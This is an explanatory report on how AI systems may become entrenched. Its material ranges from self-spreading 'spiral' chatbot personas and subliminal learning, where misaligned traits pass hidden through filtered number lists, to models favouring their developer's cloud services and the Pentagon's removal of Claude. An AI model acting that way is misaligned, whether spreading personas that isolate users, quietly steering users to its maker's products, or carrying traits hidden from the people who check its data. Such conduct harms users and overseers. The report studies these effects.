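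This complicates Douglas's reasoning about contact between AIs. He expects nothing there to select against patterns that harm people, because the patterns don't have to keep a human host healthy. In the experiment, something did select against harmful ideas, and the most likely cause is the models' training to refuse them. That training would protect only against harm the models can detect, and they might not classify a persona that slowly isolates its user as harmful. The researchers also designed these ideas to spread, so the results don't show how often such ideas would arise on their own.

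Outside the laboratory, it is hard to find cases where AIs communicated without people shaping the exchange. The users Lopez described copied and pasted messages between chatbots. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) recounts that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gained 1.5 million registered accounts within four days of its launch in January 2026, and that its agents seemed to found a religion called Crustafarianism. But according to Meyer's *When Machines Dream of Gods*, people had seeded content there and influenced the outcome.

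### Four predictions, checked in December 2026

Douglas turned the analogy into predictions and said what would count against some of them:

1. Distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to a particular route, platform or kind of user. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.
2. Behaviour that helps a pattern spread, such as seeking continuity and sharing seeds, would persist, while decorative features such as spirals would drift or be replaced.
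3. If companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would evolve within months.
4. Harm would move towards the extremes, with more mild cases, continued severe ones and fewer in between.

The prediction that distinct strains would appear has held up poorly. TechRepublic's account from August 2026 describes much the same mixture of consciousness, hidden knowledge, AI rights and spirals that Lopez had found a year earlier. Variety has grown only in the market for apps that Pollak calls "spiralware". Some of these apps speak as the user's own "higher self", and others imitate a particular guru. People designed and sold them for different customers, so their variety is closer to the result of deliberate breeding than to strains diverging on their own. Douglas allowed that strains might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, which it has.

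Spirals have also lasted better than Douglas expected. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a related style, full of references to resonance, echoes and consciousness, recurred in the instructions their search produced, largely regardless of which ideology was being spread. They think models may associate this language with spreading ideas. If so, the style is more than decoration, a possibility Douglas had raised.

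However, both results depend on how people look for cases. Someone who searches for spirals will find only the personas that still use them, and will miss any strain in which they no longer appear. The prediction about subtler personas is hard to test for the same reason, since the record looks the same whether a persona is well disguised or absent. None of the later accounts includes measurements of whether harm has moved to the extremes.

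### Beliefs, role-play and the parasite analogy

The best objection to Lopez's post came from a commenter, who compared it to a study of Christianity that treats scripture as infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe. Many users think their persona is a conscious being in trouble. Posting on its behalf is then an ordinary, if misguided, act of kindness, which can be explained without treating the persona as a parasite.

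Another reader replied that claims of sentience can help a pattern spread whether or not they are true. Lopez accepted that users act largely from altruism and curiosity, but added that chatbots also inflate users' sense of their own importance, and that something can be a parasite even if its host is willing. These replies are correct, but they don't remove the objection, because selection on patterns of text works through what people believe and choose to do. Without an account of why people share some texts and not others, the analogy can't predict which personas will spread.

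A second group of critics thinks the models are just playing a role that their training rewarded. On this view, vaguely spiritual talk pleases some users, so a model trained on approval learns to produce it and to steer suitable conversations towards it. The behaviour can therefore appear without spreading between people or models. TechRepublic cites research by Anthropic in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved open-weight models away from their usual assistant persona, while coding conversations moved them much less. Lopez also brought out similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, before the first wave of cases, so at least one model with the tendency could not have learned it from spiral posts.

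Posts dropped sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. This also fits the explanation, because we'd expect such a drop if R was below 1 and GPT-4o had been producing most of the new cases. But seeds took hold most easily in GPT-4o, so retiring it may also have lowered R. About half of the accounts that Lopez first recorded were still active on the subject, so users can keep the habit after the model that started it is gone.

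A persona can spread even if it is only role-play, because a role can be copied. Douglas compares these patterns to prions, misfolded proteins that can arise spontaneously and then convert others. A commenter on his post objected that nothing here undergoes Darwinian evolution, because computers copy weights without errors, but Douglas was writing about text. The weaknesses that Douglas himself lists in the biological analogy are more serious. Patterns of text can merge freely, so strains may never stay separate. Models, unlike parasites, can reason about how to persuade someone, and every few months companies replace the models that serve as hosts.

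The distinction between intent and fitness still holds, but it doesn't depend on the idea of parasites, because it applies to anything that people copy selectively. How much copying contributed is still an open question. To help answer it, Nyx proposes training two models that are identical except that one never sees the spiral texts posted since April 2025, then asking both neutral questions about what happens between conversations. If only the model that had seen those texts used the vocabulary of the spiral personas, it would have learned that vocabulary from the texts. If both models used it, the resemblance between personas would be poor evidence that anything had spread.

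## Does AI output tilt data and code towards the systems that produced it?

Later models inherit the text that earlier models wrote, and Dalla Riva adds that model-written code becomes infrastructure. Whether this entrenches anything depends on who can use the text and code, as with the resource in the two-variant example. They might favour the same model, other products from its developer, AI systems in general, or nobody.

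### Code that calls the developer's own services

Many programs rent services from a cloud provider, for example to store files or turn speech into text. Several companies sell close equivalents, so a programmer who asks a model for code without naming a provider leaves that choice to the model. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models choose services from the company that made them.

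The researchers wrote 20 programming tasks that several providers' services could handle, and gave them to ten models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. They counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because of the companies' partnership. Raw counts would be misleading, since a model might choose Amazon just because a lot of public code uses Amazon. So the researchers gave the same tasks to three control models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known ties to any of the five providers. A model's bias is the rate at which it picks its own provider minus the rate at which the controls pick that provider. If Amazon's model chose Amazon 60% of the time and the controls chose it 45% of the time, the bias would be 15 percentage points.

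In single answers, six of the ten models had a significant bias towards their own provider. The largest biases were 18.8 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.2 for Amazon's Nova Pro and 7.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. But Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose Amazon 13.8 points less often than the controls did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google 4.5 points less often. These differences between models from the same company are hard to reconcile with a company-wide policy of promoting its own cloud, though they don't rule out something subtler.

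The bias grew when models worked as agents, using tools over many steps to write a ten-file project. Four files covered the original task, two were helpers, and four later files did jobs that don't depend on the first choice of provider. In a project for passing messages between programs, for instance, the later files summarised messages, checked them for unsafe content, translated them and stored records. On the original tasks, the bias reached 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.8 for Nova Pro, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro now favoured Google, by 16.3 points.

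Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file in 75.6% of runs. In those runs, Google's share of the four later files was 90.3%.

| Model | Own provider in first file | Own share of later files | Same, plain prompts only | Same, one file per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.6% | 90.3% | 94.6% | 75.5% |
| Nova Pro | 56.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.9% | 79.3% | 94.7% | 87.2% |

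(The last three columns count only runs in which the first file used the model's own provider. The last column should be compared with the one before it, because both leave out prompts that listed the available services.)

One possible explanation for high persistence is that the agent may have planned all ten files at the start. To test this, Catal and colleagues had three models write one file per prompt without seeing the later tasks. Google's share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's later files then fell from 94.6% to 75.5%, so planning probably explains some of its persistence, but most of it remained. Nova Pro's figure hardly changed. GPT-5.4 Mini's fell to about 87% whether or not it could see the later tasks, so hiding them made no difference.

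Some tasks may also suit one provider throughout, so the researchers looked at tasks where the controls had picked the same provider in the first file. In these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed with Google in 91.7% of its later work, compared with 45.2% for the controls. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro also stayed with the same provider far more often than the controls, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not (48.9% against 46.5%).

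The most informative test separated the effect of the first file from a constant bias towards one provider. The researchers supplied the first file themselves, using either the model's own provider or a competitor. Later files used the same provider as the first 78.2% of the time when it was the model's own and 50.3% of the time when it was a competitor. Existing code therefore seems to influence what a model writes next, whichever provider that code uses, and so does the model's bias towards its own provider.

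The bias is also easy to override. When the prompt listed the available services, agents chose their own provider 67.3% of the time if it came first and 30.2% if it came last. They chose it 0.7% of the time if the list left it out.

This is the best evidence that AI output can favour a developer's line of products, although it directly favours the developer's cloud business rather than its models. A project full of calls to Google's storage service is expensive to move to Amazon, but a rival's coding agent may be able to maintain it just as well as Gemini. Generated code favours the models more directly when it calls a language model itself. If Gemini writes a program that sends every message to Gemini to be summarised, the program will keep using Gemini models after the programmer stops using them to write code. Catal and colleagues do not treat their results as evidence of intent, and they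 did not measure whether anyone later found it hard to switch. To measure that, a field study would have to follow such projects for a year or two and record what the companies paid to move.

### Models that choose model-written text

AI systems increasingly choose among texts as well as write them, for instance when an assistant recommends a product. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. They asked the models to recommend one from each pair. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whatever comes first.

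Model-written text might simply be better, so the researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who had written what. These are the results for descriptions by GPT-4:

| Item | Models chose GPT-4's text | People chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

For papers and films, some of the models' preference may reflect quality, since most people preferred GPT-4's versions too. Quality can't explain the result for products, where people mostly chose the human-written text. But the figures for people come from only 13 research assistants, with six judging each kind of item. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, models and people chose its film summaries about equally often.

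Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models may not have been responding to AI authorship itself, which seems likely. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, researchers told three models who had written each source document and found that the models could favour sources labelled as human. So a model may favour the style of AI text and still give more weight to a human byline. For entrenchment, the reason matters less than the effect, because most text on the web carries no such label. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) defended the quality of the human texts in *Reply to Yu et al*, pointing out that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put a lot of work into abstracts.

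Laurito's design can also show whether each model prefers its own writing, because the same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them. Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the data to test this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. After adjusting for each writer's general appeal and each chooser's general leaning, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.14). The study would have detected a 5-point preference 97% of the time, so a large one is unlikely. For products, each of the five models chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time.

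Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this interest, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculation. A more important limit is that the five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also reviews studies in which models grade answers. Several found that models gave others from the same family marks roughly 3 to 12 points higher. If a company uses one of its models to grade training examples for the next, a bias of that size could help the company's house style persist across generations.

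The evidence on ordinary choices, though, points to an advantage for AI text in general. A shopkeeper competing for recommendations from AI assistants would have a reason to write product descriptions with a model, but little reason to stay with a particular one. People would have to pay for AI to avoid being passed over, which Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". Such a tax would make it harder to do without AI but no harder to change supplier.

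### Search systems that learn the same preference

Search systems determine which texts people and models see. Many now use *neural retrievers*, which turn a query and each passage into lists of numbers and rank passages by how closely the lists match. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported that these systems rank model-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and named this effect *source bias*.

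Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the finding with four retrievers, but noticed that all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. They then tested retrievers without this training. One of these, Contriever, favoured human text. On a set of scientific questions, it put the right human passage first for 27.7% of queries and the right model-written version first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% for human passages and 31.0% for model-written ones. Other retrievers without this training favoured human text on one set of questions and model-written text on another.

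Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers that had mainly learned from relevance labels favoured model-written passages on almost every dataset, while the others gave mixed results. The researchers then trained three of the others on MS MARCO, and all three shifted towards model-written text.

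Huang and colleagues think this happens because the passages people mark as relevant also tend to be more fluent and slightly more specific than the rest. A retriever can learn to score text higher for these surface features as well as for relevance, and model-written text has them. But fluency explains only a small part of the effect. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in size, and Xion and Nejdl found that a related measure of predictability agreed with relevance little better than chance.

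Source bias can arise without anyone intending AI text to rank higher, and it could reinforce itself. Xion and Nejdl found that training a retriever on model-written passages produced a pronounced preference for them. As such passages fill the web, future retrievers may learn from more of them and show people still more. Search engine builders can interrupt this cycle. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias either by balancing the surface features of the training passages or by removing the part of a retriever's representation that encodes those features. Like the preference in recommendations, source bias favours AI text in general, so it raises the share of model-written text in what people read without making any one model harder to replace.

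### Traits that pass through strings of numbers

A more surprising effect does favour the same model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to the trait. The paper later appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026).

In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then used the rest to train a "student", which started as the same model without the owl instruction. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

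Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student in this way. Training on insecure code had made one teacher broadly misaligned, so that it gave hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but a student trained on those lists still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students with harmless teachers. A student trained on the same teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

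Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simplified version shows the idea. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training examples respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by JΔ. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

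ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

So imitating the teacher on any examples, even ones that are only numbers, moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. This holds only if the two start with identical weights, because a student with different weights has a different J, and the same outputs could move it in any direction.

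In these experiments, students learned from teachers with the same base model but generally not from others. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, probably because they reportedly share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the open models OLMo and Qwen. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters by training on unrelated answers from a teacher that was good at it, but a student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

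*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer even between small models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, but it was far weaker. When the teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students showed the teacher's preference more strongly than every control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, typically by 0.8 points.

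Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. It also weakened or vanished when the standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but only in a model with 160 million parameters.

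Subliminal learning can therefore pass a model's traits to other versions built on the same base, even through data that the developer has filtered. A rival who trains a different base model on the same data gets the visible content but little or none of the hidden trait. Personas can also spread through training data, but in text that anyone can read. Subliminal learning would contribute to entrenchment only if the trait it passed on did. A fondness for owls gives nobody a reason to keep a model. A habit of choosing the developer's own cloud could contribute, but nobody has reported testing subliminal learning with such a trait. The effect should also weaken sharply when a developer trains a new base model from scratch.

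### When models spoil their own training data

Model-written text can also harm the models that learn from it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before. The later models lost rare words and facts first, and eventually produced nonsense. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, one late model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline *model collapse*.

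A simple case shows why rare things disappear first. Suppose each generation draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, and passes on only the new curve. A sample of 100 usually misses the most extreme values, so the new curve is slightly too narrow, with on average 99% of the previous curve's variance. After 100 generations, an average of 37% of the original variance is left, and later generations can't recover the lost extremes because they don't have the original data.

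The result depends heavily on that last condition. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original human text in every generation's training data, their language models deteriorated much less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), which compares replacing old data with adding to it. In their mathematical model, if each generation learns only from the previous one's output, the error after n generations is n times the first model's error. If each generation learns from the original data and everything produced since, the error is at most

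1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error. After ten generations, that is a factor of 10 in the first case and at most 1.55 in the second. The sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

Developers don't usually throw away their old data, so a total collapse is unlikely. The milder harm falls on everyone who trains on the newer web, which makes it negative niche construction for AI in general. It may still leave some developers better off than others. Shumailov and colleagues expected text collected before language models became popular, and records of people's real conversations with AI, to become more valuable. Established companies have more of both than newcomers. AI text on the web that slightly harms every model could therefore protect the companies that already have clean data, much as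 A in the two-variant example could tolerate a handicap once it had a resource that B couldn't use.

### The forums where people stopped asking

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Its answers helped train the language models that many programmers now ask instead. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity on the site fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Stack Overflow had already been declining, so they compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Beginners and experienced users both posted less. The quality of posts, as measured by votes, didn't change much, so the site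 was not just losing trivial questions.

This damages the models' own niche, because they have fewer fresh human answers about new software to learn from. It can still entrench them, because how hard a system is to replace depends on the alternatives. Suppose that a chatbot can solve 80% of the problems people have with a new programming library, and a forum can solve 70%. Programmers move to the chatbot and stop posting. A few years later, the chatbot solves only 75% of problems with the latest library, because nobody has written about them in public, and the forum solves 30%. The chatbot has got worse, but it is harder to give up because its lead over the forum has grown from 10 percentage points to 45. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how chatbots and forums have changed relative to each other.

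Most of this advantage goes to AI in general, because a programmer who dislikes one chatbot can ask another, but some may go to particular developers. When programmers asked questions on Stack Overflow, every company could learn from the answers, including the makers of open-weight models. A question asked in a private chat leaves a record with one company, which may be able to use it to train its next model.

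The loss varies between communities. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Burtch, Lee and Chen found no comparable decline in programmers' communities on Reddit, and suggested that people also go there for company. AI agents can make up for some missing answers by reading a library's documentation and running the code, and their developers can pay experts to write new examples. A forum has a harder time recovering, because people with questions and people who could answer them have little reason to visit without each other.

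## When does an institution find that it cannot remove an AI system?

Technologies, like forums, can attract people because others already use them. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models how this affects which technology people adopt. It shows how a technology can become very hard to displace, which economists call *lock-in*, even if many of its users would have preferred a rival.

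In Arthur's model, users arrive one at a time in random order, and each adopts whichever of two systems offers the higher payoff at that moment. A system's payoff rises with the number of people who already use it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) lists Arthur's reasons for this: people learn how to use a common system, it becomes more useful as others join, and it costs less to supply on a large scale.

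Suppose a group of users gets a benefit of 10 + n from system A and 6 + n from system B, where n is the number of people already using that system. If A and B have the same number of users, this group chooses A. The table shows what happens as B gains more users than A.

| Users of A | Users of B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 20 | 18 |
| 10 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
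| 10 | 60 | 20 | 66 |

Once B leads by more than four users, even people who prefer A choose B, although neither system has got better or worse. Suppose a second group has the opposite taste, getting 6 + n from A and 10 + n from B, and each new arrival is equally likely to come from either group. At first everyone follows their own taste, including when the payoffs tie, and the lead drifts randomly. After 25 arrivals on average, one system gets five users ahead, and everyone adopts it from then on. If 60% of arrivals prefer A, everyone still ends up adopting B about 12% of the time. When B is 100 users ahead, A would have to improve by more than 96 points to attract even the people who prefer it.

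The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that harmful lock-in is common. They argued that the owner of a better system can profit by paying early users to adopt it, which would stop a worse system from becoming dominant.

An institution also has someone who can order everyone to switch at once. For example, an office might have 101 people who all use B but would all prefer A. Each gets 106 points a month from B, because 100 colleagues use it, and would get only 10 by switching to A alone. If they all switched together, each would get 110. Even if each person lost 30 points once by switching, the office would recover the loss in the eighth month. A manager with the authority to move everyone and the money to pay for it should therefore be able to end this kind of lock-in. The US Department of Defense had both in 2026, when it ordered its staff and contractors to stop using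 Anthropic's model Claude.

### How Claude became part of the Pentagon's work

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. Palantir, a defence software company, hosted it there. In July 2025, Anthropic announced a defence contract worth $200 million.

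A Reuters report in Air Force Times describes staff using Claude to search large datasets and Claude Code to write software. Palantir's Maven Smart Systems, a platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, came to rely on prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code.

Then the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the terms of use. The Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

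The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations its software may support. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the "ideological whims of Big Tech" would never hold American troops hostage. Anthropic said it remained committed to national security work and was negotiating in good faith. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) gives the argument for Anthropic's limits, which is that existing surveillance law doesn't take account of AI. The Pentagon can already collect a lot of information about people, and AI could make it far more powerful.

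Reports give different dates for the designation that followed, probably because it happened in stages. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth announced the same day that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk and barring military contractors from doing business with it. Air Force Times dates the designation to 3 March, and Scientific American reports that the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 5 March.

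Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth allowed six months for Anthropic to hand its services over to another provider. That period ended between 27 August and 5 September, depending on the start date. The Pentagon seems to have counted from one of the March dates. In July, an Air Force laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, a deadline that TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) describes as earlier than the Pentagon's.

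A replacement was available within hours of Hegseth's announcement, when OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against surveillance and autonomous weapons, but later had to amend the agreement. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

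### What had happened by the deadline

Early signs suggested that the Pentagon would need a long time to remove Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving military operations in Iran off Claude.

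Two days later, Reuters reported that some users were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. Other staff obeyed because, one official said, "no one wants to end their career over this". Some of them went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

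Most of the move took about half that time. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven had moved months earlier.

The Pentagon therefore narrowly missed its deadline. Saunders's estimate may still be right for an ordinary replacement, since the Pentagon fast-tracked this one. Michael's 90% is a rough figure from an official with an interest in the move succeeding. It measures how much work had moved, not what the move cost or whether people worked as well afterwards.

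Anthropic meanwhile challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the designation under one of them, finding it "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's criticism of the government (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also found that the government had denied the company due process and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

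On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national-security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the sort of risk the law was written for (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

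Anthropic disagreed with the appeals court and said it was considering its options, including a review by the full court. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The California ruling remained in effect, but neither court told the Pentagon to keep using Claude, so the removal could go ahead under both rulings.

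### Why Claude was hard to remove

The ordinary work of switching software explains most of the difficulty people reported. New software on a classified network has to pass a security review, whoever makes it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes "months and months and months". A source close to Palantir said swapping one model for another is simple, so replacing the model itself was a small part of the job.

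Retraining the users was harder. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had used Claude for months had learned which of its answers to check. Scientific American predicted that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Kahn also worried that users would rely too much on a new model in the first months, a tendency called automation bias. These problems come from changing models and would probably have been much the same if the Pentagon had been moving from ChatGPT to Claude.

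Some of the reluctance came from users thinking Claude was better, not from the difficulty of switching. One contractor called it "the best" and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. If he was right, habit may have explained part of the earlier preference. But ChatGPT had also changed in those six months, and Michael had good reason to praise the replacements.

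There is less evidence that Anthropic deliberately made Claude hard to replace. The company sought military work and gained from being first on the classified networks. But neither Reuters nor Scientific American describes it doing anything like storing customers' prompts in a format that rivals couldn't read. Michael himself blamed the Pentagon for relying on a single model. He said this would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

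The dependence still mattered to the negotiations. A supplier whose product is hard to replace has more bargaining power, whether or not it planned to. Its customer has to worry about being unable to remove the product and also about the supplier withdrawing it. The appeals court had the second worry, that models might shut down during operations.

Palantir's position may have become stronger. It had to replace Claude and rebuild parts of Maven, but Maven stayed in use. A platform that can run several models makes each model easier to replace, while customers put more of their data into the platform and get used to working with it. The "spores" that carried personas between companies' models had a similar effect.

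The work that Claude produced is the best candidate for niche construction. Claude Code had helped to build Maven's prompts and workflows, and developers complained that they would lose agents they had created to sift through data. A replacement therefore had to fit an environment that included Claude's output, which satisfies the first criterion. The need to rebuild parts of Maven also suggests that some of this work suited Claude better than its rivals.

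But people also write prompts to suit a particular model without any help from it, and those prompts would need rewriting too. Palantir could find out whether Claude's own output added to the work by comparing how long it took to move workflows written by Claude and similar ones written by people. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Catal and colleagues found that some models' code favours their developers' cloud services, but nobody seems to have tested whether Claude's code favoured Anthropic in a similar way.

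None of these reports contains evidence that Claude acted to prevent its removal. Kahn described the Pentagon's version as closer to a chatbot than to an agent that acts freely, so it would have had little opportunity to do so. The staff who resisted its removal had their own reasons, such as not wanting to lose workflows they had spent weeks on.

### Replacing a model and doing without AI

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models, so the case doesn't show whether it could have managed without AI. The staff who returned to Excel could evidently still do some of the work by hand, although an official described the change as wasteful. Other staff were becoming more dependent on AI in general. One official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another, who pays for Claude at home, said that 20 minutes there produced as much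 as four hours on government systems, partly because the government systems did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox.

Hila's paper models how people come to depend on AI output that they no longer check. Users decide how much work to delegate and how much of the result to verify, and adjust both as they see how the AI performs. If enough of its answers are acceptable, they settle into a routine and change it only when they begin to think the model is unreliable. Hila then considers what happens when many people do this, whether they decide alone, copy those around them or follow an institution's rules. Without shared rules or communication, choices that make sense for each person can create a prisoner's dilemma that lowers everyone's standards of evidence.

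Suppose ten colleagues each use AI to write a report that all ten rely on. Checking one report takes its author three hours and saves each of the ten, including the author, one hour of dealing with errors. An author who checks spends three hours to save one hour of their own time, so nobody checks. If everyone checked, each person would spend three hours and save ten.

Hila thinks that institutional norms can prevent this outcome, and in the example a rule that everyone must check would leave each person seven hours better off. But the rule works only while people still know how to check. If they got so out of practice that checking a report took 12 hours, checking would take more time than it saved, and the office would have little reason to bring the rule back. The office would then depend on AI, though not on any particular supplier. Hila's argument is theoretical, so we can't infer from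 it how often real offices reach this point.

There is some evidence that people lose skills after adopting AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

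The study was observational, so a difference in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that removed the AI would at first do worse than it did before buying it. Using the system would therefore have made it harder to give up, even if the software had no lasting effect on the hospital's records or equipment. Switching to a rival product might avoid most of this problem, because the doctors would again have help.

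An agency can also take on more decisions than its staff can review. The clearest example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than AI. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with averages calculated from tax records and demanded repayment when the two didn't match. Staff had previously handled about 20,000 possible overpayments a year, but the automated system raised about that many each week.

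The government stopped relying on these averages in November 2019, while facing a legal challenge. It could do so without first hiring thousands of reviewers because people's incomes did not depend on the debt notices. If an agency used automation on that scale to decide who receives a benefit, it could not switch the system off without stopping payments until it found staff to make the decisions.

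## What is deliberate power-seeking, and how is it measured?

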